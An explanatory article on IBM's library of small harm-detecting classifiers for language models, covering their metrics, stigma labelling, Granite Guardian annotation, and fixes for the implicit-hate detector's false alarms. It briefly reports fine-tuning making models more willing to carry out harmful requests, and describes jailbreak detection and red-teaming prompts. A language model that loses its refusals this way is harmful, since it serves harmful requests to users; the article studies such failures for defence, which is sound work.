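# Inkit Padhi and IBM's library of detectors for safe and reliable language models

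## What the detectors are and why IBM built them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write text that is hateful, biased, dangerous or untrue. A company that builds a product on one often cannot fix this in the model itself, because retraining is expensive, the company may reach the model only through a paid connection to someone else's servers, and examples of the harm it worries about may be scarce. Researchers at IBM therefore built a library of "detectors", small, separate programs that each read a piece of text and report whether one particular harm is present. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group built the library, what it is for and where it falls short.

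Fine-tuning is another reason to keep the check outside the model. Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it a little more on examples from their own field, and this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The IBM group relied here on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that two leading models of the time became more likely to carry out harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reported the same pattern in two open models after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and computer code.

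Fine-tuning can compromise a language model's safety, but the evidence doesn't support Achintalwar and colleagues' claim that it "inevitably" does. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) make only the weaker claim in *SafeTune*, citing an audit of published models in which results differed between safety tests even within a single model family. They also count more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing the damage, but these require access to the model's weights, training or inner workings, which a customer who rents a model doesn't have. A detector needs only the text, and fine-tuning the language model doesn't change the detector, although it may change the kind of text the detector has to judge.

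Achintalwar and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2024 with 35 names. A later version lists 38 in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what. Inkit Padhi, a researcher at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, is one of the 38. The corresponding authors are Manish Nagireddy and Prasanna Sattigeri. Padhi had a larger part in the follow-up work. He and three others wrote *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to fix one detector's false alarms. He is also listed first on *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which replaced many small detectors with one general model. The published 2025 version marks him and several others as equal contributors.

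### How a detector works, and how to tell a good one

Most of the 2024 detectors are models like BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model that can classify text but does not write it. To make a detector, the IBM team gathers or generates examples of a harm, labels them, and trains a BERT-like model on them until it can predict the label for new text.

A detector usually gives text a score between 0 and 1. In *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*, Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee (2024) give an example from their detector for hate, abuse and profanity, which IBM shortens to HAP. "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003. Replacing "nice" with "bad" raises the score to 0.36, "shamelessly bad" raises it to 0.61, and a swear word raises it to 0.98. The user picks the threshold for flagging text. At 0.5, the detector flags only the last two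 sentences.

A detector becomes a guardrail when an operator uses it to check a language model's inputs or outputs while people are using the model. According to IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, when the filter in IBM's commercial product flags a user's prompt, the user sees a notice that the system rejected the input as inappropriate. When it flags text in the model's answer, a short notice replaces that text.

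Several measures of quality recur in papers on detectors, and a hypothetical example illustrates most of them. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 texts, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 120 texts, of which 80 are harmful and 40 are not.

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 80 of 120, or 67%.
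- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. A low value for either one drags it down.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector wrongly flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

Precision depends heavily on how common the harm is. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were harmful, the same detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 44 others, so its precision would fall to about 15%. In a workplace tool, where nearly everything people write is harmless, most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low.

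Two other measures use the scores directly. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful text a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the detector's scores match how often the texts are actually harmful. About nine in ten of the texts that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.9 are harmful.

### The ten detectors

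Achintalwar and colleagues sort their detectors into four groups. The last column of the table gives the text that each one has to read.

| Group | Detector | What it flags | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful and discriminatory language | Explicit hate | Open hatred, abuse or profanity (HAP) | Prompt or response |
| | Implicit hate | Hostility by insinuation, without slurs or swearing | Prompt or response |
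| | Stigma | Prejudice against a group trait, such as not hiring a babysitter because of her facial scars | Prompt or response |
| | Gender ambiguity | A pronoun that could refer to more than one person, such as "she" after a mention of a CEO and an assistant | Prompt and response |
| Context and norms | Social norms | Text that breaks a shared norm, such as the one against cheerleaders booing their own team | Prompt or response |
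| | Blocklisted topics | Subjects that are off limits in a particular application | Prompt or response |
| Information hazards | Unfaithfulness | Claims that the supplied source text does not support | Prompt and response |
| | AI-generated text | Text that a machine wrote | Prompt or response |
| Deception and harm | Covert safety | Physical danger that is not obvious, such as advice to light a match to find a gas leak | Prompt or response |
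| | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Prompts engineered to make a model misbehave | Prompt |

The harm a detector looks for determines which text it must read. A jailbreak is an attack on the model made through the prompt, so a jailbreak detector must read the prompt. A detector that checks whether an answer is faithful to a document must read both the answer and the document, which arrives with the prompt.

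The paper calls all ten of these harms, but some do harm only in certain circumstances. With an unclear "she", the concern is that a language model will use a stereotype to decide who is meant. Machine-written text is a problem mainly when someone passes it off as their own. Stigma is hard to detect because people disagree about what counts as stigma. Most of the detectors judge a single exchange, so they can miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. The group listed detecting that kind of harm as future work.

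### What IBM used them for, and what it proposed

One of the clearest uses of the detectors is filtering training data. IBM ran the explicit hate detector over the text it had collected to train Granite, its own family of language models. Tillmann and colleagues report that the detector scores every sentence, and IBM discards a document if too many of its sentences score above a threshold. The reasoning is that a model trained on less abuse will produce less of it.

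IBM was also checking live output in 2024. The explicit hate, implicit hate and stigma detectors ran in an experimental laboratory where more than 25,000 people inside IBM tried out prompts. The paper names only these three of the ten detectors as running there. The trial, held before the detectors might be added to IBM's commercial AI platform, watsonx, produced many false alarms. The HAP filter did reach customers. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* lists it alongside a filter for personal information and a Granite Guardian model.

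The group also used detectors to grade safety tests. Open-ended answers are hard to grade because there is no single correct reply to compare them with, but a detector does not need one. IBM had built two such tests: AttaQ, which uses provocative questions, and SocialStigmaQA, which checks for answers that amplify stigma. The group then used several detectors to measure the share of harmful answers. This method is quick and repeatable, but a detector's errors distort the results. For example, a detector that mistakes careful answers for prejudiced ones will give a careful model a bad score.

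Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, can expose faults in both the language model and the detectors. IBM built a web page for it where a user writes a prompt or picks a ready-made one, such as one in which a well-qualified Muslim applicant asks whether he will get the job. The language model answers, and a detector scores each sentence of the answer and marks the harmful ones in red. The user can then rewrite whatever is harmful and report any label that looks wrong. The team planned to use these reports to correct the detectors but had not yet done so.

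Tillmann and colleagues also suggest using the HAP score to steer a model as it writes. In their example, the model ranks a crude insult highest among five candidate endings for a sentence about an ethnic group. When they add a second score for how free of abuse each candidate is, a harmless ending moves from fourth place to first, without retraining the model. This is a single hand-picked example, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works. They also propose using the detector as a source of rewards in further training, to push a model toward cleaner text.

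Achintalwar and colleagues mention a related technique, in which a detector guides the creation of text that closely resembles an existing passage but gets the opposite label. One method they cite for this comes from a 2021 paper by Nishtha Madaan, Padhi and two others, so here the library drew on Padhi's earlier research.

Governance, meaning the rules and records by which an organization controls its models, was mostly a plan. The paper calls it a "potential capability" of IBM's commercial platform. An organization could refuse to release a model until its output passes a toxicity check, then keep measuring after release and step in if the model drifts outside a set range. The paper also says IBM uses detectors to vet models from outside suppliers, but gives no example.

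### Are small classifiers cheaper and more transparent?

By 2024, developers commonly used one language model to grade another's output. Achintalwar and colleagues object that this is expensive, that the grader has its own biases, and that no one can fully document what went into its training. They argue that small classifiers are cheaper and more transparent.

IBM's small English HAP model has the best speed figures. Tillmann and colleagues cut the standard BERT-Base design from twelve layers to four and made each layer narrower. They trained the small network first to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and then to detect HAP.

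| Time per text | BERT-Base | Four-layer HAP model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-core CPU (ordinary processor) | 63.7 ms | 9.4 ms | 6.8 times |
| A100 GPU (data-center chip) | 9.3 ms | 3.9 ms | 2.4 times |

The small model filtered 50 files of book text in 574 seconds, against 1,958. That saving matters when cleaning the enormous collections of text used to train a language model. Yang Zhao, an IBM researcher, said in eeNews Europe's *a toxic language filter built for speed* that thorough checking is practical only if the filter is light and fast. IBM (2024) released the model openly that September, with 38 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It advises users who want a better F1 score to use its twelve-layer version, since the small model gives up some accuracy for speed.

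However, these timings only compare one small classifier with another. Nagireddy and colleagues provide better evidence of how small classifiers compare with a language-model judge. They tested detectors of social bias against Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama Guard needed several hours on an A100 GPU to process about 10,400 texts. It was also much more accurate, wrongly flagging 9% of the harmless texts, while the best of IBM's small systems wrongly flagged 33%. The test was hard for small models because its harmless texts were replies to hate speech and often repeated the prejudice they were rejecting.

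Their claims about ordinary processors (CPUs) are less convincing. They say that Llama Guard cannot run on a CPU, but models of that size can, although slowly. They also say that their own two-model system takes a few hours to process 180 texts on a CPU. That seems inconsistent with the HAP timings, since at 64 milliseconds a text, two BERT-sized models should finish in under half a minute.

Small models can sometimes match larger ones on accuracy. The best version of IBM's unfaithfulness detector reached an average AUC of 0.82 over nine test sets, the same as a competing model with 11 billion parameters. Small models seem better suited to checking an answer against a source than to judging whether a sentence is prejudiced, though this comparison rests on only two results.

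The group argues that its detectors are transparent because their builders know exactly which examples they trained them on. This is true and useful to an auditor, but for some detectors another language model wrote part of those examples, and that model's training is as hard to document as any other's. Knowing the training data also doesn't explain why a detector flagged a particular sentence. A language model may do better here because it can put its reasons into words. *ShieldLM* (2024) presented a language-model detector designed to explain its verdicts and follow rules that the user sets. IBM's small models offer less explanation. For the "shamelessly bad" sentence, Tillmann and colleagues can show that the fragment "shame" carried the most weight, so a user can see what triggered the filter but not why the sentence counts as abuse.

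## Deciding what counts as harm and labelling examples

Before training a detector, people have to define the harm it should detect and label examples of it. Achintalwar and colleagues are more critical of their own work on this step than anywhere else in their paper. They argue that a classifier enforces the categories its builders chose when they defined the harm and labeled the data. Users later see a score or a blocked message, but not how the builders reached that result. The group takes this argument from *Sorting Things Out* (1999), in which Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every category favors one point of view and silences another.

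Harm is easier to label for some detectors than for others. Few people would deny that lighting a match to find a gas leak is dangerous, but people often disagree about whether a remark about immigrants is prejudiced. The paper gives several reasons why such remarks are hard to label. The right label can depend on who wrote the text, what they meant and who they expected to read it, but a labeller usually sees only the words. Outsiders can also misread the words. Members of online communities that promote eating disorders, for example, use altered terms to get past moderators. Labellers also draw on their own experience, so two careful people can disagree about a sentence without either making a mistake.

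### The stigma detector

Stigma depends on what a social group looks down on, so a trait stigmatized in one community may be accepted in another. IBM found hardly any labelled examples of stigma and had a language model write some. The team started from a list of 93 stigmas that the psychologist John Pachankis and colleagues published in 2018. They gave the model three to five worked examples and instructed it to continue the pattern with other stigmatized groups. One example includes a request for "subtle statements that showcase bias and stigmas", but the sample answer is the blunt claim that only straight people are good and deserve to be loved. The team then labelled the model's sentences by hand. The paper doesn't report how many people did the labelling, and its appendix gives detailed test results for two other detectors but not for the stigma detector.

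The paper prints two of the generated sentences alongside questions about the context they leave out. To take an invented example, a labeller deciding whether "People from other countries do not have the same values as us" is stigma would need facts that the sentence doesn't give. The table shows how those facts could change the label.

| Missing fact | Suggests the sentence is harmless | Suggests stigma |
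|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A researcher explaining why a questionnaire needs rewriting for each country | A landlord explaining why he turned down a tenant |
| Whether the speaker agrees with it | A teacher quotes it in order to challenge it | A columnist asserts it |
| What comes next | "So we should ask them what they want" | "So we shouldn't hire them" |
| Who it covers | National averages | Every person from abroad |

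The sentence is true as a claim about national averages. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) draws on the World Values Survey, where two broad dimensions of values account for over 70% of the variation between countries. A labeller judging the sentence's accuracy may therefore mark it harmless, while one judging whether people ought to talk this way may mark it as stigma. Achintalwar and colleagues describe both approaches, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record which one the labeller used.

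Synthetic data solved IBM's shortage of examples but made the problem of context worse. A labeller could in principle look up the author of a real post and the conversation around it, but a sentence that a language model wrote on request has no conversation around it and no author with an intention, so the labeller has to imagine both.

The group names two dangers. First, in a commercial product, the detector would apply one group's view of stigma to every customer's text, and if IBM released the dataset openly, other companies' detectors could reproduce that view. Second, the detector may work worse for people who define stigma differently, and users who disagree with it may not get a good explanation. The group had not yet measured this second effect.

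Saakyan and colleagues have since tested whether a rater's cultural zone, meaning a set of countries with similar values, helps to predict how that person rates an item. They looked through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of the eight, cultural zone helped to predict ratings even after they accounted for standard demographics such as age and gender. It explained only about 5% of the variation between individual raters, roughly as much as demographics did. But they also estimate that labelling without regard to culture would pass about 10% of items as safe when raters from at least one cultural zone would call them unsafe. Hiring labellers from more countries would catch some of these items, although most of the differences between raters would remain.

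### What the group recommended and what IBM did next

Achintalwar and colleagues recommend limiting each definition to the harms that matter where the detector will be used. They want builders to work with the people a detector is meant to protect, learn their vocabulary, and ask whether detecting those terms would help them. For labelling, they recommend using several labellers with different backgrounds, giving them detailed instructions, and recording disagreements. They also suggest changing the definitions when labellers or experts object.

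IBM had a chance to follow this advice later in 2024, when it collected human labels for Granite Guardian, its general risk-detection model. Padhi and colleagues hired labellers through a company called DataForce, and three people independently judged each pair of prompt and response. They marked the prompt and the response each as safe or unsafe and chose from eight categories: bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behavior, refusal by the AI, and other.

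Roughly 10,000 prompt-response pairs were labelled in three rounds, each pair three times. The first round covered 7,000 pairs, with prompts from a public collection of conversations released by Anthropic and new responses written by three language models. For the second, the team ran an early version of Granite Guardian on further examples and picked 1,000 for which its scores for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal. The team had to balance these deliberately because the early model had classified only 409 of 11,000 responses as unsafe. The last round covered about 2,000 pairs with synthetic prompts.

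The paper's table lists 18 labellers, all in the United States and eight of them in Florida. Eleven are women. Ten are white, four African American, three Latin American or Hispanic, and one Native American, and none is listed as Asian. All but three have at least a bachelor's degree. Padhi and colleagues call the group diverse, which is fair for sex and ethnicity but much less so for nationality or education. The table doesn't cover religion, disability or sexual orientation, all of which matter for judging stigma.

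Agreement between the labellers ranged from 0.670, for jailbreaking in responses, to 0.894, for unethical behavior in prompts. For bias it was about 0.87. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the statistic. If 0.87 is a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, agreement was very high. If it is the share of matching labels, it could mean very little. Two people who each marked a random 5% of texts as biased would still agree on about 90% of the texts (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), because both would leave most texts unmarked. The paper also gives no agreement figure for the overall safe-or-unsafe label, although its main tests of harmful content rely on that label.

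The table compares the recommendations with what the Granite Guardian paper describes.

| Recommendation | What Padhi and colleagues describe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several labellers per example | Three, working independently | Met |
| Different cultural backgrounds | Some ethnic variety, one country | Partly met |
| Detailed instructions with definitions and examples | A one-line definition and one example per category, which the paper prints | Partly met |
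| Narrow definitions suited to the setting | Separate categories, plus a general one for anything "universally harmful"; users can write their own definitions | Partly met |
| A record of disagreement | Agreement by category, but no account of how three labels became one | Partly met |
| Work with affected communities and people with lived experience | None described | Not visibly met |
| Definitions revised after feedback | None described | Not visibly met |

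The general category is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper. In March, Achintalwar and colleagues called it a critical first step to acknowledge that people define harm differently. By the end of the year, Granite Guardian's definition of harm was content "considered universally harmful", and labellers had instructions to mark anything "unsafe by common-sense". People with different backgrounds are likely to disagree about what common sense counts as unsafe.

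The example of bias in the instructions, a speaker who doesn't want to hire an "orange" person, is also odd. An invented group spares labellers another insult to a real one, but it removes the history and the differences in power that, according to the 2024 paper, make something a stigma.

Padhi and colleagues admit several of these limits. They write that judging harm often requires knowing the author's intent and the circumstances, which Granite Guardian doesn't fully take into account. They add that labellers had little incentive to fill in the subcategories thoroughly, that nuanced content remains subjective, and that it is expensive to label more data while keeping the labellers diverse. They don't discuss what it means to draw every labeller from one country.

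### Does recording disagreement make a better detector?

Some disagreement among labellers is error, and a detector shouldn't learn from it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement. Labellers may misunderstand the task or make mistakes in it, the instructions may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. A majority vote treats all three alike, but they need different responses. Better training and quality control help with mistakes, clearer wording helps with ambiguity, and a difference in values calls for a discussion about whose view should count.

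IBM's labellers agreed least about jailbreaking, apparently because the category was ambiguous. The instructions define jailbreaking as manipulating an AI system, which a user does in a prompt, and Granite Guardian checks only prompts for it. But labellers could also apply the category to the AI's response, where its meaning is unclear. A better definition would probably have helped more than a wider range of labellers.

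Safety labels can be unstable. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new human labellers reviewed prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and agreed with the original harmful-or-safe label on only 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. They were more likely to overturn a "safe" label when the prompt was adversarial, meaning its writer had disguised the request. This suggests that the original automated labelling had missed some real harm, so part of the disagreement was error that relabelling could correct.

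To find out why people disagree, a team has to keep each person's labels, not just the majority label. Oesterling and colleagues use individual labels to work out which features of a text, such as a mention of ammunition, lead a given labeller to call it unsafe. In tests on language models acting as labellers, their method predicted the labels with more than 80% accuracy.

Developers can also train a detector on the disagreement between labellers. If two of three labellers call a text unsafe, a majority vote sets the training target to 1, while a "soft" label sets it to q = 2/3. The usual training loss for a predicted probability p is −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)], which is lowest when p = q. Training therefore pushes the detector's score for that text toward 0.67 with the soft label and toward 1 with the majority label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this is why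 soft labels tend to improve calibration and help models handle new data.

That case is about classifiers in general and doesn't establish that soft labels would improve a stigma or harm detector. Three votes also give only a rough estimate of what people think. If 90% of people consider a text harmful, three labellers would still split on it about 27% of the time. And when the dissenting vote is a mistake, a soft label trains the detector to give an uncertain score to a clear example. Keeping the votes is worthwhile because a team can then investigate disagreements and try both methods, but it is still unclear whether training on them makes a safety detector more accurate.

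However a team trains it, a deployed filter must either block a message or let it through. Someone has to set the rule, and a single rule that users can learn and challenge has advantages over a filter that tries to reflect every view. Doing without a filter wouldn't avoid the problem, since the language model's own training also reflects somebody's idea of harm. Records of how labellers voted can help an operator choose a rule that suits the setting. A service for schoolchildren might block any text that resembles examples one labeller in three called unsafe, while a tool for researchers who study hate speech might block only text that resembles examples every labeller called unsafe.

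## Training a detector and correcting its false alarms

IBM's detector for implicit hate looks for hostility expressed without slurs or swearing, such as a question about where to buy a Ku Klux Klan hat for a drive through the ghetto. A list of banned words won't catch that, so the detector has to learn from examples. Achintalwar and colleagues describe how they trained it, how it did in tests, and how they tried to fix its excessive false alarms.

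### Training and test results

The team took a standard BERT model and fine-tuned it on four public datasets:

- Latent Hatred, a benchmark built for implicit hate speech.
- A set of remarks about identity groups, some abusive and some not.
- Online comments from a collection called Civil Comments, limited to those with a high rating for attacking someone's identity.
- 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old posts to internet discussion groups, which the team treated as entirely harmless.

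The team trained the detector for 50 passes through the data and kept the version with the best F1 on separate validation texts. They then tested it on held-out texts from each source.

| Test texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 0.616 | 0.724 | 0.665 | 0.754 |
| Identity groups | 0.729 | 0.891 | 0.802 | 0.752 |
| Civil Comments | 1.0 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.974 |
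| 20 Newsgroups (all harmless) | – | – | – | 0.676 |

The high Civil Comments scores mean little because the team had selected only hateful comments, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 1.0 in every column. The implicit-hate row is the most useful because implicit hate is what the detector is meant to detect.

The paper doesn't give a false positive rate for that row, but it can be calculated from the balanced accuracy of 0.747 and the recall of 0.724. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that the detector doesn't flag. That share is therefore 2 × 0.747 − 0.724 = 0.770, so the false positive rate is about 23%.

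Suppose a language model writes 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are hateful. The detector would catch about 72 of the 100 hateful outputs and wrongly flag about 2,280 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 3% of its alarms would be correct, and its F1 would be about 0.06. Its F1 was much higher on the test set because about a third of the texts there were hateful. Choosing a model by F1 on such a set puts far too little weight on false alarms if the detector will mostly read harmless text.

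Achintalwar and colleagues argue that a miss is worse for the end user than a false alarm, because the user may see something harmful. That is reasonable for a single text, but people soon stop trusting a filter whose alarms are false 97 times out of 100, and it no longer protects them.

Users of IBM's experimental laboratory reported many false alarms from the implicit-hate detector, and a few other detectors had the same tendency. IBM's paper doesn't give a number. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that when Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety model from Meta, checked Polish prompts, over 92% of the texts it flagged were safe by its own definition. The *Bielik Guard* paper attributes this to poor calibration on Polish, though precision also falls when harmful prompts are rare.

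### Testing on text that a language model wrote

People wrote most of the training text, but a guardrail mainly checks text written by language models. To see how much this mattered, the IBM team asked several language models provocative questions and had human or AI judges label the answers. The team then compared those labels with the detector's.

Writing such questions takes some care. A model asked bluntly whether a group is lazy will usually answer no. It may give a worse answer if the question cites "history and empirical evidence" and asks whether one group is lazier than another. The team used a language model, Mistral-7B, to write varied questions because it was capable enough to produce good ones and didn't refuse to write them.

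The detectors did badly on long answers because most of the training examples were short. They also struggled with the intricate, evasive answers of cautious models such as Meta's Llama 2. However, the team treated the judges' labels as correct, so when an AI judge made a mistake, a detector's correct answer could be counted as an error.

### Adding harmless text

The simplest repair was to train the detector on more harmless text. The detector had wrongly flagged 85% of about 5,000 test texts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, all of which counted as harmless. After the team added 20 Newsgroups to the training data, accuracy on the test texts rose from 0.15 to 0.95.

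The test texts came from the same collection as the new training texts, so this result doesn't show that the detector improved on harmless text in general. The team acknowledge that it may have overfitted, meaning it learned the peculiarities of this collection. The paper's main results table gives an accuracy of 0.676 on the same kind of data, for a detector whose training included 20 Newsgroups. The team don't explain why this differs from the 0.95. At 0.95 the detector would wrongly flag one harmless text in 20, and at 0.676 about one in three.

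Raising the threshold for a flag to 0.7 also helped, bringing accuracy on the 20 Newsgroups texts to 0.78 without any retraining on them. If the earlier threshold was 0.5, the usual default, most of the false alarms were borderline, with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. But a higher threshold can also make the detector miss more hate speech, and the team don't report how much recall fell.

### Averaging five models

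The team also found that the detector was overconfident, giving more extreme scores than its accuracy justified. They trained five copies from different random starting points and averaged their scores, a method called ensembling. The copies tend to give similar scores on easy texts and different scores on unfamiliar ones, so averaging moves the scores for unfamiliar texts toward the middle.

They measured the effect with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. Averaging the five models cut this error from 0.11 to 0.04. With the threshold at 0.7, it also raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.90 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection none of the five had trained on. On the ordinary implicit-hate test, accuracy stayed at 0.77 and F1 fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. Running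 five models also loses much of the speed that makes small detectors attractive.

Temperature scaling improves calibration with less work. It divides a model's raw score z by a constant T before turning it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). A T above 1 moves every probability closer to 0.5. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found them all overconfident. Hu's use of temperature scaling, with one constant per model, cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

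Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it doesn't remove any false alarms at that threshold. A well-calibrated model can also classify texts badly; the best-calibrated of the five models that Hu ranked missed 54% of the harmful texts. For IBM's purposes, the improvement on 20 Newsgroups matters more than the lower calibration error, because it means the detector flags fewer harmless texts.

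### Letting the detector abstain

Conformal prediction lets a detector decline to answer when both labels remain plausible. A simplified version works like this:

1. Take labelled texts that the detector hasn't trained on. IBM used about 4,000.
2. For each text, measure how badly the correct label fits the detector's output. One such measure is 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label.
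3. Choose a cutoff that 90% of these measurements fall below.
4. For a new text, keep every label that falls below the cutoff. If both "hate" and "not hate" remain, abstain.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. If the detector gives a text a 0.9 probability of hate, "hate" has a misfit of 0.1 and "not hate" has a misfit of 0.9, so only "hate" remains. At a probability of 0.6, the misfits are 0.4 and 0.6. Both labels remain, so the detector abstains.

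IBM used a more elaborate measure, aimed for 90% and achieved 90.4%. That figure overstates how often the detector picked the right label, because it abstained on 38% of the texts and an answer that includes both labels can't be wrong. On the texts where it chose one label, accuracy was 0.85, up from 0.77 on the full test set. F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.70 and precision from 0.66 to 0.74, while recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66.

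Somebody still has to decide what happens to the other 38%. The table shows the consequences, calculated from the paper's rounded figures, so its numbers are approximate.

| What happens to the abstentions | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No abstaining: the detector labels everything | 68% | 18% |
| The operator lets them all through | 31% | 6% |
| The operator blocks them all | 84% | 36% |
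| A reviewer labels them all correctly | 84% | 6% |

About half of the texts on which the detector abstained were hateful, so neither blanket rule works well. Human review gives a much better result, but it requires 3,800 decisions for every 10,000 texts, or about 21 hours of work at 20 seconds each. It is also too slow when someone is waiting for a chatbot's reply. The result assumes a perfect reviewer, but people often disagree about what counts as hateful.

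Abstaining helps only if the detector's confidence is low on the texts it gets wrong. Hu sent the least confident half of each model's decisions to review and measured the errors in the rest. One model's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but another's was still 24.7%.

The 90% guarantee also requires new texts to resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. IBM's test met this condition because it used more texts from Latent Hatred. The false alarms in the laboratory came from a different kind of text, so the results don't show whether abstaining would have prevented them.

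### Confusing use with mention

In July 2024, Nagireddy, Padhi and colleagues offered a more specific explanation in *When in Doubt, Cascade*. They call their detector a social-bias detector, but it is apparently the same model as the implicit-hate detector, since the training sources and test results match exactly. Three of the four authors labelled Llama 2's answers by hand. At first they too blamed long, evasive wording. They then found what they call the true reason in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, a 2024 paper by Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues.

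A sentence that calls "All Muslims are terrorists" a harmful stereotype mentions a prejudiced claim without asserting it. Many of Llama 2's answers did the same, beginning with words like "It is not accurate to say that" and then repeating the prejudice from the question. The detector flagged the repeated words despite the rejection. Nagireddy and colleagues don't report what share of the false alarms had this cause, but a later test in their paper supports this explanation. The detector wrongly flagged 82% of replies that argued against hate speech, compared with about 23% of the harmless texts in its ordinary test.

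Larger models made the same mistake less often. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to identify hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of such replies. They then explained the difference between use and mention in the prompt, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. The false alarm rate fell to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. IBM's detectors can't follow written instructions, so they had to learn the difference from training examples.

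### Generating 300,000 contrasting examples

Nagireddy and colleagues first prompted Mixtral, an open language model, for a list of social biases. After one round of additions, the list had about 50, grouped under headings such as religious bias and ageism. For each bias, they repeatedly prompted Mixtral for pairs of statements on the same subject, one biased and one unbiased. Mixtral generated nearly a million pairs in about a day. Removing the many duplicates left just over 300,000 individual texts.

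In principle, contrasting pairs stop a detector from relying on the subject alone. If "pagans" appears equally often in biased and unbiased statements, the detector can't infer the label from that word. The team say their pairs "precisely mapped" to use and mention, but the examples in the paper don't support this. One pair sets "Pagans are superficial and materialistic" against a statement that pagans have different values and that some emphasize spiritual growth. The unbiased statement doesn't mention the prejudice in order to reject it, and the prompt required only a benign statement without stereotypes. Training on such pairs could help teach a detector that talk about a group isn't always hostile, but it gives less practice with sentences that repeat a prejudice and then deny it.

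### The two-model cascade

The team had two detectors with different strengths. One had learned from human-curated data to recognize bias, and the other had learned from the synthetic pairs to separate use from mention. The cascade combines them:

1. The bias detector reads the text. If it finds no bias, the text passes.
2. If it does find bias, the use-mention detector reads the same text.
3. The cascade flags the text only if the use-mention detector labels it as use.

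The cascade flags a text only when both detectors flag it. It therefore can't raise more false alarms than either detector alone, but it also misses every hateful text that either one misses.

The main test had 10,396 texts, half of them hate speech and half replies written to counter it. A smaller test of 180 texts allowed a comparison with GPT-4. In the table, "false alarms" means the share of replies wrongly flagged, and "missed" means the share of hate speech not flagged.

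| System | Parameters | False alarms, 10,396 texts | Missed, 10,396 texts | False alarms, 180 texts | Missed, 180 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bias detector | 110 million | 82.4% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 18.9% |
| Synthetic training only | 110 million | 36.6% | 4.1% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Cascade | 2 × 110 million | 32.7% | 8.3% | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | 9.3% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
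| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 1.8% | 16.6% | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | – | – | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the synthetic data. Training on it alone more than halved the false alarms and slightly reduced the misses. Adding the bias detector in front removed about 205 more false alarms but let through about 220 more hateful texts, so the cascade is hardly better overall than the use-mention detector alone. The paper's introduction claims "minimal impact" on misses, yet the miss rate rose by two-thirds, from 5.0% with the original detector to 8.3% with the cascade.

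### Was it competitive?

The cascade was well behind the best models of the time on accuracy, though Nagireddy and colleagues call its performance competitive. In the main test, Llama Guard raised fewer than a third as many false alarms and also missed less hate. The cascade missed only half as much hate as Llama Guard 2, as the team rightly point out, but it flagged about 18 times as many harmless replies.

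In the 180-text test, the average of the two error rates was 14.4% for GPT-4 and 32.8% for the cascade, which missed 47.8% of the hate speech. These results don't support the team's claim that the version of the cascade they particularly recommend, whose use-mention detector was trained on only about 1,000 synthetic examples, is on par with much larger models. GPT-4 also had a lower average error than both Llama Guard models, although the team write that both beat it by a significant margin. With 90 texts of each kind, those three models are too close to rank, but the cascade's gap is too large to put down to chance.

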